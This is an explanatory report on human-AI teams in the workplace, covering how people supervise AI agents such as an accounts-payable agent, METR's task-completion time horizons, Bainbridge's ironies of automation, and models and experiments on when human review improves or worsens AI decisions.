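# Human-AI teams at work: trust, oversight and managing AI colleagues that outperform their supervisors

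## What a human-AI team is and who supervises it

A human-AI team has at least one person and at least one AI system working towards a common goal, and the AI system has some freedom to decide, adapt or communicate by itself. Schmutz, Outland and colleagues (2024) use this definition in *AI-teaming*, a review of the research. In companies, the AI member is often an AI agent, a system that uses software tools to carry out tasks with several steps. Someone still has to assign, review or approve the agent's work, and that person is its supervisor, whatever their job title.

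*Putting AI on the Org Chart* (Wiles, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) describes an imaginary AI agent called Heath Ledger that works in accounts payable, the office that pays a company's suppliers. It has a job title, a place on the finance team's workflow chart and a monthly performance review. When an invoice arrives, the agent extracts the supplier's name, the amount and the due date, matches the invoice to a purchase order (the company's record of what it agreed to buy) and drafts a short memo on any discrepancy, such as a missing order number or a wrong price. In routine cases it recommends approving, rejecting or holding the invoice. It can request missing documents or schedule the invoice for the next payment run without asking anyone, but only a human manager can release the money.

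Wiles and colleagues use the term "AI employee" for an AI agent to which an organisation has given a standing role. The software may be identical to that of an agent a clerk runs from their own screen, but the role and the authority that comes with it are different. Of the 1,261 managers they surveyed, 23% work in organisations that list AI agents on their organisation charts.

Microsoft offers an agent of this kind in its accounting software, Business Central. Microsoft's *Payables Agent overview (preview)* describes an eleven-step process in which staff called "agent supervisors" take part in four steps. They look over the incoming email, help when the agent cannot identify the supplier, review any new supplier record the agent creates, and confirm or change the draft invoice. Microsoft scheduled a public preview of matching invoices against orders and receipts for January 2026.

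### Tool, subordinate, peer or boss

The same software can have four different roles in relation to staff. A clerk who pastes an invoice into a chatbot and asks for a summary is using AI as a tool. The clerk is still the author of the result and is responsible for it.

The agent Heath Ledger is a subordinate. It produces the draft, and a person who did not do the work reviews it at the end. Wiles and colleagues borrow a distinction from the economists Aghion and Tirole between formal authority, which is the right to approve, and real authority, which is effective control that comes from initiative and information. A manager who signs a packet that the agent assembled keeps formal authority, but may know little about the invoice beyond what the packet contains.

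When AI works as a peer, the person and the agent each do part of a job and depend on each other's work. Lou, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Unraveling Human–AI Teaming*, call a group a team only if it has shared goals, assigned roles and interdependence. Some companies already describe AI agents as peers. A logistics executive told Wiles and colleagues that the firm's agent was "technically an equivalent peer on your team", with a job description and targets. The term is disputed. Schmutz and colleagues think that many of the "AI teammates" in published experiments are really tools, and Lou and colleagues point out that an AI system, unlike a human peer, cannot be fully responsible for a decision.

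AI can also manage people. Algorithmic management is software that assigns, times, rates or disciplines workers. In accounts payable, it might assign the difficult invoices and score each clerk on how fast they clear them. Lou and colleagues cite research in which people saw task assignments by an algorithm as fairer than assignments by a human. Even an AI agent that reports to a human can end up directing some of that person's work, because it gives its supervisor a new task whenever it is unsure and stops to ask for help.

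### When the supervisor steps in

Human oversight is a person's ability to understand, check, correct and stop what an AI system does. A person can exercise it before, during or after the system acts, and Microsoft's *FAQ for Payables Agent* describes all three in one product.

The agent needs a person's approval before it creates a supplier record or turns a draft into a purchase invoice. This is the strictest arrangement, because a mistake takes effect only if someone approves it, but also the slowest. The supervisor can monitor other steps in a side panel that shows the agent's progress and reasoning as it works, and users can stop a task at any point. Monitoring takes less time per invoice but depends on someone looking at the right moment. Afterwards, the supervisor can review a timeline of every step the agent took. This review can be unhurried, but it is of limited use for actions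 that no one can undo, such as a payment that has already left the bank.

These checks can disappear over time. Microsoft intends some review steps to become optional, depending on how a company configures the agent, and users can already skip the review of incoming email. The volume of work creates pressure to skip reviews. The agent handles up to 100 emails a day. At that volume, if each email held one invoice, a supervisor who did nothing else for eight hours would have less than five minutes per invoice. Review capacity is the amount of work that the available people can check properly in a given time, and a faster agent does not increase it.

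### What it means to outperform a supervisor

On particular tasks, an AI system may produce better work on average than its supervisor, finish sooner or draw on wider knowledge. The Payables Agent can search the whole supplier list and all past transactions for a match, which no clerk could do from memory. But Microsoft warns that the agent cannot understand business context as people can. Even an agent that does better work on average can be wrong in cases where the supervisor would have been right.

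The most widely shared measurement of what agents can do unaided comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines an agent's time horizon as the length of task, measured by how long a human expert needs, that the agent is predicted to complete with a given reliability. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt most of the tasks and records how long the successful attempts take. It then runs each agent six times on every task, fits a logistic curve relating the chance of success to the human time, and finds where the curve crosses 50% or 80%. A two-hour horizon therefore describes how hard the tasks are, not how long the agent works. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

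*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), the paper that introduced the measure, found that horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. By May 2026, METR was warning that its estimates above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it then had. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues published an update with longer and more open-ended tasks, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, on 20 November 2026. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, relays press figures on that update, which put the horizon of recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at about a human working week and the doubling time at about 3.6 months.

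Headline time horizons usually refer to 50% reliability, which is far below what most supervisors would want. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) quotes METR's figures for GPT-5, OpenAI's leading model of August 2025, as 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% and 25 minutes at 80%. A supervisor who wanted GPT-5 to succeed four times in five therefore had to give it tasks less than a fifth as long. METR does not report a 99% horizon, partly because it would need many more tasks, and very short ones. The 50% figure also averages over tasks with very different success rates. On tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and varied on the rest, and a supervisor cannot tell from the horizon which group a given task belongs to.

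METR's tasks are mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, so none of these figures applies directly to invoices. The tasks are also self-contained, with success criteria that a program can check, and the human times are for someone new to the project, such as a recent hire. Agents do worse on messier work. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR's staff asked models to design new AI evaluations for the November update and found none of the designs useful. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Ramez Naam argues from data inside OpenAI and Google that horizons on real research tasks are much shorter and growing more slowly. He mainly objects to extrapolating the benchmark to ordinary work, which METR also cautions against.

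Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports September 2026 results for GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle environments. The model needed on average 51.7% fewer actions per level than human solvers. Its headline score of 99.9% depended on OpenAI's own software around the model, and with the benchmark's neutral software it scored 62.7%. An agent's performance at work will likewise depend on the system that a company builds around the model.

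### Bainbridge's argument

Psychologists were writing about people who supervise better-performing machines long before AI agents existed. Lisanne Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983) discusses the control rooms of process plants, with further examples from aircraft cockpits. She argued that designers automate a job because they regard the human operator as unreliable, but leave the operator with the tasks they could not work out how to automate. Those tasks are usually monitoring the system and taking over when it fails.

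The skills an operator needs to take over from an automatic system fade without use, so an experienced operator may have become inexperienced after years of only watching it. Knowledge of how the plant behaves fades too, because people retain it by using it and seeing the results. An operator who has not been controlling the process also lacks a current picture of it; Bainbridge noted that manual operators might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the plant was doing. Yet operators take over when something unusual has gone wrong, so they need more skill than average. The first people to monitor an automated plant can rely on what they learned when they ran it by hand, but their successors never had that practice.

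Monitoring is also difficult. Bainbridge cited laboratory work showing that even highly motivated people cannot maintain effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when very little happens. Alarms can detect problems instead, but someone has to notice when an alarm is broken. Making operators keep a log does not solve the problem either, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

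Her deeper objection, that "the human monitor has been given an impossible task," would hold even if the monitor were perfectly attentive. A company installs the automatic system because it does the job better than the operator, then asks the operator to check its work. If the computer decides faster and weighs more factors than a person can, the person cannot follow each decision in real time and can only judge whether the result looks acceptable. And if the company brought in the computer because human judgement was not good enough, it is unclear why human judgement should settle a disagreement.

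Bainbridge suggested that operators could run the process by hand for a short period in each shift, or practise on simulators. Where they must check decisions in detail, she said, the computer should work by methods and at a speed they can follow, even if this is less efficient. All of this costs money, and her last irony is that the most successful systems, which rarely need intervention, may need the greatest investment in training.

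Bainbridge supported her argument with earlier studies but did not test it as a whole. It applies imperfectly to office work because a doubtful invoice, unlike an unstable chemical process, can wait until tomorrow. She thought people could be impressive problem solvers when they had no time pressure, though in an office that advantage depends on how long the queue is. Her points about loss of practice and the difficulty of checking a better performer do not depend on urgency, so they apply directly to accounts payable. How much skill supervisors of AI actually lose has to be measured.

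### How many organisations use agents

The consultancy McKinsey surveyed 1,719 people between 4 May and 8 June 2026. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) reports that 40% of respondents from organisations with revenues of at least $1 billion were scaling AI agents in one or more business functions, up from 27% a year earlier. Scaling is the phase after experiments and pilots. The share stayed at 22% among smaller organisations. Agents are still uncommon within any single function. IDM's *Agent Use Follows Industry Value, Not Hype* lists 12% of all respondents for IT, 11% for knowledge management, 10% for software engineering and 3% for manufacturing.

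The benefits of AI are clearer for individuals than for companies. Eighty per cent of respondents who use AI at work said it had improved their own productivity, but only 37% of respondents said it had had any effect on their organisation's operating profit, about the same as in 2025. These are respondents' own estimates, and 1,078 of the 1,490 who described their personal experience of AI were executives or senior managers. Among the middle managers and staff below them, 47% reported a strain such as stress or mental fatigue, compared with 31% of the senior group.

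### Trust, oversight and pace

The first issue for a company in this position is trust. Trust is an attitude, while reliance is behaviour. A manager who doubts Heath Ledger but signs its memo anyway is relying on it. Over-reliance means accepting wrong output, and under-reliance means rejecting correct output. Trust is calibrated when it rises and falls with the system's reliability on the task at hand. Microsoft's agent explains its suggestions in short notes, which the company says will help users gain trust and confidence. To calibrate trust, the notes would also have to lower a supervisor's confidence when a suggestion is bad.

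A person may not be able to usefully check work that they could not do as well themselves. Suppose that a clerk working alone books 85 invoices in 100 correctly, an agent alone books 92, and the two together book 90. The clerk does better with the agent's help, which is called augmentation. The pair still does worse than the agent alone, so there is no complementarity, which requires the person with AI to do better than either does separately. The pair could get those two extra invoices wrong through false overrides, in which a supervisor replaces a correct AI output with a wrong one. A supervisor who is unsure may instead escalate the work, asking for a further review before anyone signs off. Researchers also work on scalable oversight, methods meant to let people supervise AI systems more capable than themselves, usually with help from other AI.

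Pace is about what happens to employees' workload, targets and standing when an AI system sets the speed and standard of performance.

Several kinds of evidence bear on these questions. Theory such as Bainbridge's can identify a mechanism but not the size of its effect. Laboratory researchers know the right answer and assign people to conditions at random, so they can count errors and isolate causes, but the tasks are short and the setting can be artificial. Schmutz and colleagues describe one study in which participants found their AI teammate hard to communicate with, although the "AI" was a person. Experiments in companies use experienced staff and more realistic tasks, but usually cover only a few firms or occupations for a limited time.

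Work records cover far more activity and show what people did instead of what they remember doing. They are less useful for identifying causes because, as Wiles and colleagues note, organisations choose both which AI systems to deploy and how to describe them. Surveys and interviews capture experiences that logs don't record, but people are poor at predicting change. In McKinsey's 2025 survey, 32% of respondents expected AI to shrink their workforce within a year, but in 2026 only 14% reported that it had. Case reports can trace a failure step by step and prove that it is possible, but they can't show how often it happens because people rarely write reports when supervision works.

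## When a weaker supervisor improves a stronger system's work

A supervisor who is worse at a job than an AI system can still improve the system's work, as long as most of the answers they change were wrong. A few simple models show when this happens, how much it is worth and whether a company has reason to pay for the supervision.

### The override condition

Suppose that an AI system is right with probability a. When it is wrong, the supervisor puts the answer right in a share c of cases. When it is right, the supervisor replaces the answer with a wrong one, a false override, in a share f of cases. The accuracy of the reviewed work is then

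a(1 − f) + (1 − a)c

The term a(1 − f) is the share of output that is correct and that the supervisor leaves alone, and (1 − a)c is the share that is wrong and that the supervisor corrects. Without review, accuracy would be a, so review helps only if (1 − a)c is greater than af, meaning the supervisor corrects more errors than they introduce.

Improving an AI's work gets harder as the AI gets better, because there are fewer errors to correct and more correct answers to spoil. Suppose an agent processes 1,000 invoices and its supervisor corrects 30% of its errors. If the agent is right 90% of the time, it makes 100 errors and the supervisor corrects 30. Spoiling 30 of the 900 correct invoices would cancel that gain, which is a false override rate (f) of 3.3%. If the agent is right 99% of the time, it makes 10 errors and the supervisor corrects three. Spoiling three of the 990 correct invoices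 would then cancel the gain, which is an f of 0.3%.

The condition is equivalent to c/f > a/(1 − a). With a 90% accurate agent, the supervisor must be more than nine times as likely to change a wrong answer as a correct one, and with a 99% accurate agent, more than 99 times as likely. On yes-or-no decisions, a supervisor who reverses answers at random is just as likely to change a correct answer as a wrong one, and so lowers the accuracy of any system that is right more than half the time.

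In *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other*, Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026) prove a version of this condition for yes-or-no decisions. They assume that the AI is more accurate than the person and that when the two agree, their shared answer is the final decision. The pair is then more accurate than either alone if and only if the AI is more likely to be wrong than right when the person overrules it.

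Whether a weaker supervisor improves a stronger system's work depends on whether they can tell when they know better than the system, not on their own accuracy. Campagner and colleagues link this ability to metacognition, the monitoring of one's own judgement. In the question-answering experiment *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), people working alone got slightly more than a third of the questions right, the best AI on each team got about three quarters, and teams of people and AI systems got 81.7%. Only 7.7% of the final answers differed from both of the AI responses the people were given, so the people contributed mainly by choosing well between them.

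Campagner and colleagues also collected data from seven studies in which clinicians made a diagnosis, saw an AI system's answer and then made a final decision. Their counts are detailed enough to work out c and f for each study.

| Task | AI alone | Clinicians alone | Final decision | AI errors corrected (c) | Correct AI answers overturned (f) | Break-even f |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knee MRI | 80% | 76% | 77% | 66% | 20.0% | 16.3% |
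| Heart traces (ECG) | 70% | 59% | 66% | 29% | 17.3% | 12.2% |
| Bleeding risk, endoscopy | 83% | 73% | 78% | 49% | 16.3% | 9.6% |
| Inflammatory lesions, endoscopy | 81% | 78% | 80% | 39% | 9.9% | 9.4% |
| Ulcerative colitis, endoscopy | 80% | 83% | 84% | 63% | 10.4% | 15.7% |
| Colorectal lesions, endoscopy | 73% | 77% | 80% | 42% | 5.5% | 15.5% |
| Spinal X-rays | 78% | 79% | 88% | 86% | 11.2% | 24.6% |

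In all seven studies, the clinicians did better with the AI than without it, which is called augmentation. But in the four studies where the AI was stronger than the clinicians, their final decisions were less accurate than the AI alone. On the knee scans, for example, the radiologists corrected 203 of the AI's errors but overturned 249 of its correct answers.

Campagner and colleagues call this a "dominance trap", in which a strong AI discourages people from correcting it. Their counts only partly fit this explanation. The radiologists corrected a larger share of the AI's errors than clinicians did in either of the successful endoscopy studies, but they made the results worse overall because they also overturned one in five of its correct answers. The comparison is also limited because it was not a controlled experiment, and the researchers simulated the AI in all four unsuccessful studies,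 so its mistakes may not have resembled those of a real product.

People without medical training also make false overrides. In *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (2025), participants saw verdicts from a lie-detection model that was right about 90% of the time, but their own final judgements were right 76% of the time. By the formula above, they must have overturned at least 15% of the model's correct verdicts.

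A company would struggle to find out whether its supervisors meet the condition. Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026), in *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, point out that measuring complementarity requires knowing the right answers, which become known only after the decision, if at all. The samples also have to be large when the agent is 99% accurate. An auditor who examined 1,000 correct outputs and found no false overrides could be 95% confident only that f was below 0.3%. The auditor would have only about ten errors per 1,000 decisions from which to estimate c. If the supervisor had caught three of those ten, c could plausibly be anywhere between about 7% and 65%.

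Ferrario and colleagues cite a meta-analysis as evidence that complementarity is hard to achieve, but they also object to using it as the goal. A poor clerk and a poor AI agent can do better together than apart and still do badly. An average gain can hide a loss for one group of customers or patients. As a measure, complementarity also ignores how large the gain is and how much effort it takes.

### When some errors cost more than others

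Accuracy counts every mistake equally, but paying a fraudster matters more to a company than incurring a late fee. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 decisions and gets 99% right. One of its ten errors costs 1,000 units and the other nine cost 1 unit each, for a total loss of 1,009 units. A supervisor reviews every decision, corrects 30% of the errors and wrongly overrides 1% of the correct decisions. Each wrong override costs 1 unit.

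This supervisor fails the accuracy test because an f of 1% is more than three times the break-even level. They correct three errors on average but introduce about ten, so accuracy falls from 99.0% to 98.3%. But the expected loss falls too, from 1,009 to about 716, because review removes 30% of the original loss and false overrides add back only about 10. The whole saving of about 290 comes from the three batches in ten where the supervisor catches the expensive error. In the other seven, the supervisor misses it and the company ends up slightly worse off than it would have been without review.

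The calculation assumes that the supervisor is as likely to catch the expensive error as a cheap one. The expensive one may well be the hardest to see, because a fraudster designs an invoice to look genuine. If the supervisor never caught it but still caught 30% of the others, review would raise the loss to about 1,016. But because that error is a thousand times worse than the rest, review would break even if the supervisor caught it only about 0.7% of the time.

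False overrides can be expensive too, such as when a supervisor releases a payment that the agent had rightly put on hold. In this example, review costs more than it saves once the average false override costs more than about 31 units. The company must also count the cost of the supervisor's time. A saving of about 290 units over 1,000 reviews is 0.29 units per review, so the company loses by reviewing everything if each review costs more than that.

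A company can improve these figures by reviewing only some of the work. If the expensive error is always among the 100 largest invoices, a supervisor who checks only those still saves about 300 on average and makes about one false override instead of ten.

It can also review only the cases where the agent is least sure. Suppose the agent flags 50 of the 1,000 invoices as doubtful, and eight of its ten errors are among them. The agent is right on only 84% of the flagged invoices, so a supervisor who corrects 30% of the errors there breaks even at an f of 5.7% instead of 0.3%. The supervisor does not see the two errors about which the agent was confident.

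Cases that a model is unsure about may also be hard for people. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) tested people on items where a model had low confidence. Showing them the model's two candidate answers raised their accuracy by 17.4 percentage points when the model was right, but did not significantly improve it when the model was wrong. The value of c in the formula probably varies with the kind of case and how the AI's answer is presented.

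### Information overlap and correlation neglect

The override condition takes c and f as given. In *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026) try to explain why a supervisor succeeds or fails. In their model, a person has some information about an uncertain fact, such as how much the company owes a supplier. The AI makes a recommendation based on its own information, and the person combines that recommendation with what they already know to make a decision.

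Their central result splits the effect of the AI's help into two parts. The marginal value of the AI's information is how much a perfect reasoner with the same knowledge as the person being helped would improve by seeing the recommendation. The behavioural penalty is how much the real person loses by using the recommendation imperfectly. The benefit of assistance is the marginal value minus the penalty, so people do worse with the AI's help whenever the penalty is larger.

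The value an AI adds to an expert's judgment can be very different from how good the AI is alone. Amin and colleagues give the example of a disease that affects one person in 1,000. A doctor and an AI each detect 70% of cases and each raise a false alarm for 1% of healthy people. If only one of them is consulted and raises the alarm, the patient has a 6.5% chance of being ill, which may be too low to justify treatment. If both raise it, and they rely on separate evidence, the chance is 83.1%, which may be high enough. Conversely, an accurate AI that reads the same X-ray as an expert may add almost nothing to what the expert already knows.

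Amin and colleagues measure this redundancy by information overlap, the share of the AI's evidence that the person already has. If an agent bases its figure on ten pieces of evidence and the clerk already knows two of them, the overlap is 0.2. They argue that overlap depends more on the type of work than on the generation of AI. As long as an improving system draws more evidence at random from the same pool, the overlap stays about the same.

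The behavioural penalty in Amin and colleagues' main analysis comes from correlation neglect, the habit of treating two opinions as independent when they rest on the same evidence. A clerk reads a purchase order and concludes that the company owes $4,000, and the agent reads the same order and reaches the same figure. The clerk now feels twice as sure, although both figures come from one document and are both wrong if it is wrong. Amin and colleagues take this habit from earlier experiments, including one with radiologists.

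To see what follows, measure the AI's information in units of the clerk's own, and suppose that the clerk knows as much from the documents as anyone would know before opening them. As the AI improves, one of three sequences occurs, depending on the overlap:

- **Low overlap (below 0.5).** Even a weak AI helps, because it mostly brings new evidence. The assisted clerk does best until the AI becomes much stronger, and then the AI does best alone. At an overlap of 0.2, this happens when the AI has about 3.1 times the clerk's information.
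- **Intermediate overlap (0.5 to 0.75 in this example).** A weak AI makes the clerk worse, because double-counting does more harm than the little new evidence does good. At an overlap of 0.67, the clerk should work alone until the AI has about 0.7 times their information, and with the AI between 0.7 and about 1.1 times. Beyond that, the AI should work alone.
- **High overlap (above 0.75).** The assisted clerk is never the best option. The clerk does best alone until the AI has more information than they do, and the AI does best alone from then on.

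All three sequences end with the AI working alone. Amin and colleagues conclude that automation is inevitable if AI keeps improving and people do not get better at using it.

### Whether automation eventually wins

The conclusion depends on how far AI can improve, and in the model that improvement has a limit. The AI gets better by collecting evidence from the pool it can reach, but a clerk may know things outside that pool. For example, the supplier may have admitted to the clerk over the phone that half the goods were damaged.

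If the overlap is again 0.2 and the AI cannot access half of the clerk's evidence, the other half makes up a fifth of everything the AI could ever collect. The AI can therefore collect at most 2.5 times the clerk's information, but it needs about 3.1 times to do better than the assisted clerk. Even when the AI has collected all it can, the assisted clerk has an expected loss of 0.272, compared with 0.286 for the AI alone, despite still double-counting evidence. At the same overlap, the AI alone can do better only if it has access to more than about 62% of the clerk's evidence.

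This protection may be temporary. Amin and colleagues acknowledge that new sensors or data sources can enlarge the pool. For example, a company could record supplier calls and give the agent the transcripts. The clerk's advantage would then depend on evidence not yet in the system.

The other condition is that people's use of AI does not improve. In the model, a person who weighed the evidence perfectly would never be worth replacing, because their own information would always add something. No one reasons perfectly, but companies can change how people and AI systems combine their judgements without waiting for people to reason better.

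*Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) tested several ways of presenting an AI fact-checking assistant on items where the underlying model had low confidence. Raters who saw the evidence the assistant had found, but not its verdict, were right 79.3% of the time when the verdict was correct, up from 71.3% without help. When the verdict was wrong, they were right 64.0% of the time, compared with 61.5% without help, so the assistant's mistakes did not measurably reduce their accuracy. Seeing the evidence lets raters tell which of it is new to them, which they could otherwise miss because of correlation neglect.

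*Beyond AI advice* (2026) tested an arrangement in which a person and an AI decided separately and an independent second person broke any tie. When the AI was right and the first person disagreed, the tiebreaker sided with the AI in 71% of cases. People who received the AI's answer as advice accepted it in only 34% of such disagreements. When the AI was wrong, the tiebreaker arrangement was about 12 percentage points less accurate than giving advice, but it was more accurate overall because the AI was usually right. If a few errors are very expensive, as in the invoice example, the tiebreaker arrangement could still be the worse choice.

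The model leaves out several things that matter at work. It assumes that people know exactly how accurate the AI is and misjudge only the overlap. The clinicians who overturned correct answers may have had a different problem, such as overconfidence in their own judgement. Amin and colleagues leave overconfidence and aversion to algorithms for later work, and they have no measurements of overlap in real occupations. The model also leaves out wages. The assisted clerk in the example above beats the AI by about 5%, and a company might well decide that this is not worth a salary.

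### The cost of checking

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) build their argument on that cost in *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (artificial general intelligence). They compare the cost of having AI do a task with the cost of having a person verify the result. They say the exact threshold of human parity does not matter for their case.

In their model, the cost of automating a task falls as computing power and recorded knowledge grow. The cost of verifying it is the expert's wage, multiplied by the time until the outcome is known and divided by the expert's experience. Verification therefore stays expensive when outcomes are slow to appear or experienced people are scarce. More experienced experts check work faster, but they can still cost more per task if wages rise faster than experience.

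A company automates a task when AI is cheaper than a person, and verifies the work when checking costs less than the company is willing to spend. Catalini and colleagues call work that passes both tests the "safe industrial zone". Work that is cheap to automate but too expensive to verify falls into the "runaway risk zone". More computing power lets companies automate more tasks but doesn't make those tasks easier to check, so the amount of automated, unverified work can grow even if nobody becomes more careless.

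Liability determines whether a company deploys such work anyway. Suppose checking an invoice costs $5 and prevents $6 of harm on average. A company that bears all the harm will check. If half the harm falls on suppliers or customers, the check saves the company only $3, so the company does better to skip it. Catalini and colleagues add that checking has some of the features of a public good. A company that develops good methods and keeps records of past failures helps others verify their own systems, but pays the full cost itself. Buyers who cannot tell checked from unchecked work will also tend to choose whichever is cheaper, which puts careful companies at a disadvantage.

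A second AI could do the checking at low cost. Catalini and colleagues warn that if it shares the blind spots of the system it checks, it will approve the same mistakes, and the company will overestimate how much of its work has been verified.

Software that summarises an agent's behaviour can help an expert check more work in the same time, simulated practice can train new checkers, and designers can make agents act cautiously when nobody is watching closely. Some results are also far easier to check than to produce. A mathematician can verify a proof without knowing how the AI found it, and a clerk can confirm in seconds that an invoice total matches a purchase order.

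The argument's main weakness is that its assumptions contain much of its conclusion. In the basic equations, computing power lowers the cost of automating but does not affect the cost of human checking, so the gap between the two is almost guaranteed to widen. Better software could lower both costs, and only measurement can show which falls faster, but Catalini and colleagues do not estimate how either changes. They take wages, checking budgets and the growth of computing power as given, and they only sketch the extensions on liability and AI checkers. They also assume the size of the errors that AI systems share, and their claim that these errors are a severe problem rests on that assumption.

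Catalini and colleagues' formula for the cost of checking is also odd for many office tasks. A duplicate payment might come to light only when the supplier sends its quarterly statement three months later. The formula gives that check a far higher cost than one with an immediate answer, even if both take a clerk five minutes. The researchers justify this by treating the wait as a period in which the checker is responsible for an undiscovered error. That makes sense for a venture capitalist whose investments take years to succeed or fail, but less sense for a payment that the company can recover from next month's bill.

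Even if these objections are right, a company has an incentive to skip checks whenever checking costs it money and part of the harm falls on someone else.

### Formal and real authority

Even when a company pays for review, the reviewer may not make the decision. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes formal from real authority to explain relations between human bosses and their subordinates. A boss who gives a subordinate more real authority encourages initiative but loses some control.

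Real authority comes from information, so a manager who knows only what is in Heath Ledger's packet has little basis for disagreeing and will usually sign. In the override formula, c and f are then close to zero, and the reviewed work is almost exactly as accurate as the agent's. The review does no damage, but it takes time and puts a human signature on a decision that the agent effectively made. A manager who occasionally rejects a packet at random to show that they are paying attention does worse than one who signs everything.

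Aghion and Tirole list conditions that affect how much real authority subordinates have. An overloaded boss has too little time to become informed, and urgent decisions, such as a payment due that afternoon, have a similar effect. Performance measurement and the number of superiors also matter. A company that assigns an agent's supervisor more invoices to approve can therefore give the agent real authority without changing anyone's formal powers.

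The theory was written about people, and half of its central trade-off may not apply to AI agents. A human subordinate whose proposals are constantly overruled may stop trying to find good ones. An AI agent does not get discouraged in this way, so tight control has fewer drawbacks for a company, and the main one is the time it takes the supervisor.

The company can also decide what information the supervisor gets. It could ask the supervisor to work through a few invoices each week from the original documents before seeing the agent's recommendations. The supervisor would then have evidence that the agent had not selected, and a reason to disagree when their own conclusion differed from the agent's.

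## Laboratory experiments on reviewing a better system's decisions

On average, people in laboratory experiments do better with an AI system's help than without it, but the two together do worse than the better of the two alone. The main evidence is *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), a meta-analysis that statistically combined 370 effect sizes, or measured differences in performance, from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. It included only experiments that tested people alone, AI alone and the two together. The AI-alone results are needed to tell whether people improved the AI's work.

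### The size of the effect

The experiments measured performance in different ways, such as by accuracy, size of error or quality. To combine the results, Vaccaro and colleagues converted each one to Hedges' g, which is the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation (a measure of how widely individual scores spread around the average). Hedges' g also includes a small correction because small samples tend to exaggerate differences.

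Suppose clerks working alone book an average of 85 invoices in 100 correctly, with a standard deviation of 10, and clerks with an AI agent book 91.4. The difference is 6.4 invoices, or 0.64 standard deviations, so g is 0.64. If the scores follow a bell curve, the average assisted clerk does better than about 74% of clerks who work alone. Researchers conventionally call a g of 0.2 small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large.

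| People and AI together, compared with | Hedges' g | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | +0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| The better of people or AI | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| The better of the two, where people were better | +0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
| The better of the two, where AI was better | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |
| The better of the two, decision tasks | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
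| The better of the two, creation tasks | +0.19 | −0.09 to 0.48 |

The experiments therefore found augmentation on average, but no complementarity. Where the AI was better than the people, its help raised their performance by 0.74, more than the overall average, but they still did much worse than the AI alone. A company that only compares its staff before and after they get an AI system could therefore see its largest gains on tasks that the AI would have done better by itself. In MIT Sloan's *When humans and AI work best together*, Vaccaro says organisations tend to overestimate how well their existing systems work. She recommends randomised experiments that compare people alone, the AI alone and the two together.

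Participants in decision tasks chose from a fixed set of options, while those in creation tasks produced something open-ended, such as a text or an image. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that creation tasks suit joint work because a person can supply the idea and let the AI fill in the routine details. They had only 34 effect sizes for creation tasks, too few to show that the gain was real, although the difference between the two kinds of task was statistically significant. Showing people the AI's confidence or an explanation of its answer made no significant difference.

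These averages are a poor guide to any particular workplace. Nearly all the variation in the results (97.7%) came from real differences between the experiments rather than chance. About 85% of the effect sizes came from decision tasks, and in over 95% of the systems a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, so the meta-analysis mostly describes this one way of working. Only three experiments divided the work between people and AI in advance. Vaccaro and colleagues found signs that studies in which AI helps people are more likely to be published, so the figure of 0.64 may be too high. They found no such signs for the comparison with the better of the person or the AI alone.

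### Knowing when to defer

Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate the split with an experiment by Cabrera, Perer and Hong. Participants from the same pool used the same interface to judge whether hotel reviews were fake and to classify photographs of birds. The AI was right 73% of the time on each task.

| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
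| Bird images | 81% | 73% | 90% |

The override formula in the previous section implies that participants overturned at least 5.5% of the AI's correct verdicts on hotel reviews and corrected at least 63% of its errors on the bird images.

Vaccaro and colleagues hypothesise that people who are worse at a task are also worse at deciding when to defer to the AI. For example, someone who knows birds can tell when the AI has misread a photograph and when their own identification may be wrong, but someone who cannot spot a fake review has little basis for either judgement.

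The example fits the hypothesis but does not establish it. An accuracy of 55% in telling genuine reviews from fake ones is barely better than chance, so participants may have had almost no useful information about the reviews. If so, even people with perfect judgement about when to defer would have accepted nearly every AI verdict. A proper test would need participants who are less accurate than the AI overall but have relevant information it lacks.

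*AI, Take the Wheel*, the question-answering experiment described earlier, comes closer to such a test. The teams beat their best AI even though their human members were much less accurate, so being worse at a task does not always make someone a bad judge of who is right.

### Feedback and learning

People might defer more wisely if they were told when they had been wrong. In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) reviewed the 74 papers in the meta-analysis to see whether participants had a chance to learn. In the typical study, participants worked through about 30 cases in a single session, with no practice and no information about the right answers. Only 10 papers included conditions that gave participants the correct answer after each case.

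Berger and colleagues, like the original analysis, compared human-AI teams with whichever did better alone, people or AI. The average effect size (g) was −0.17 without feedback and +0.12 with it. Neither was clearly different from zero, and the evidence for a difference between them was weak. The difference was larger in studies where the AI explained its answers, with g at −0.31 without feedback and +0.30 with it. Explanations may help only if people can learn which ones accompany wrong answers.

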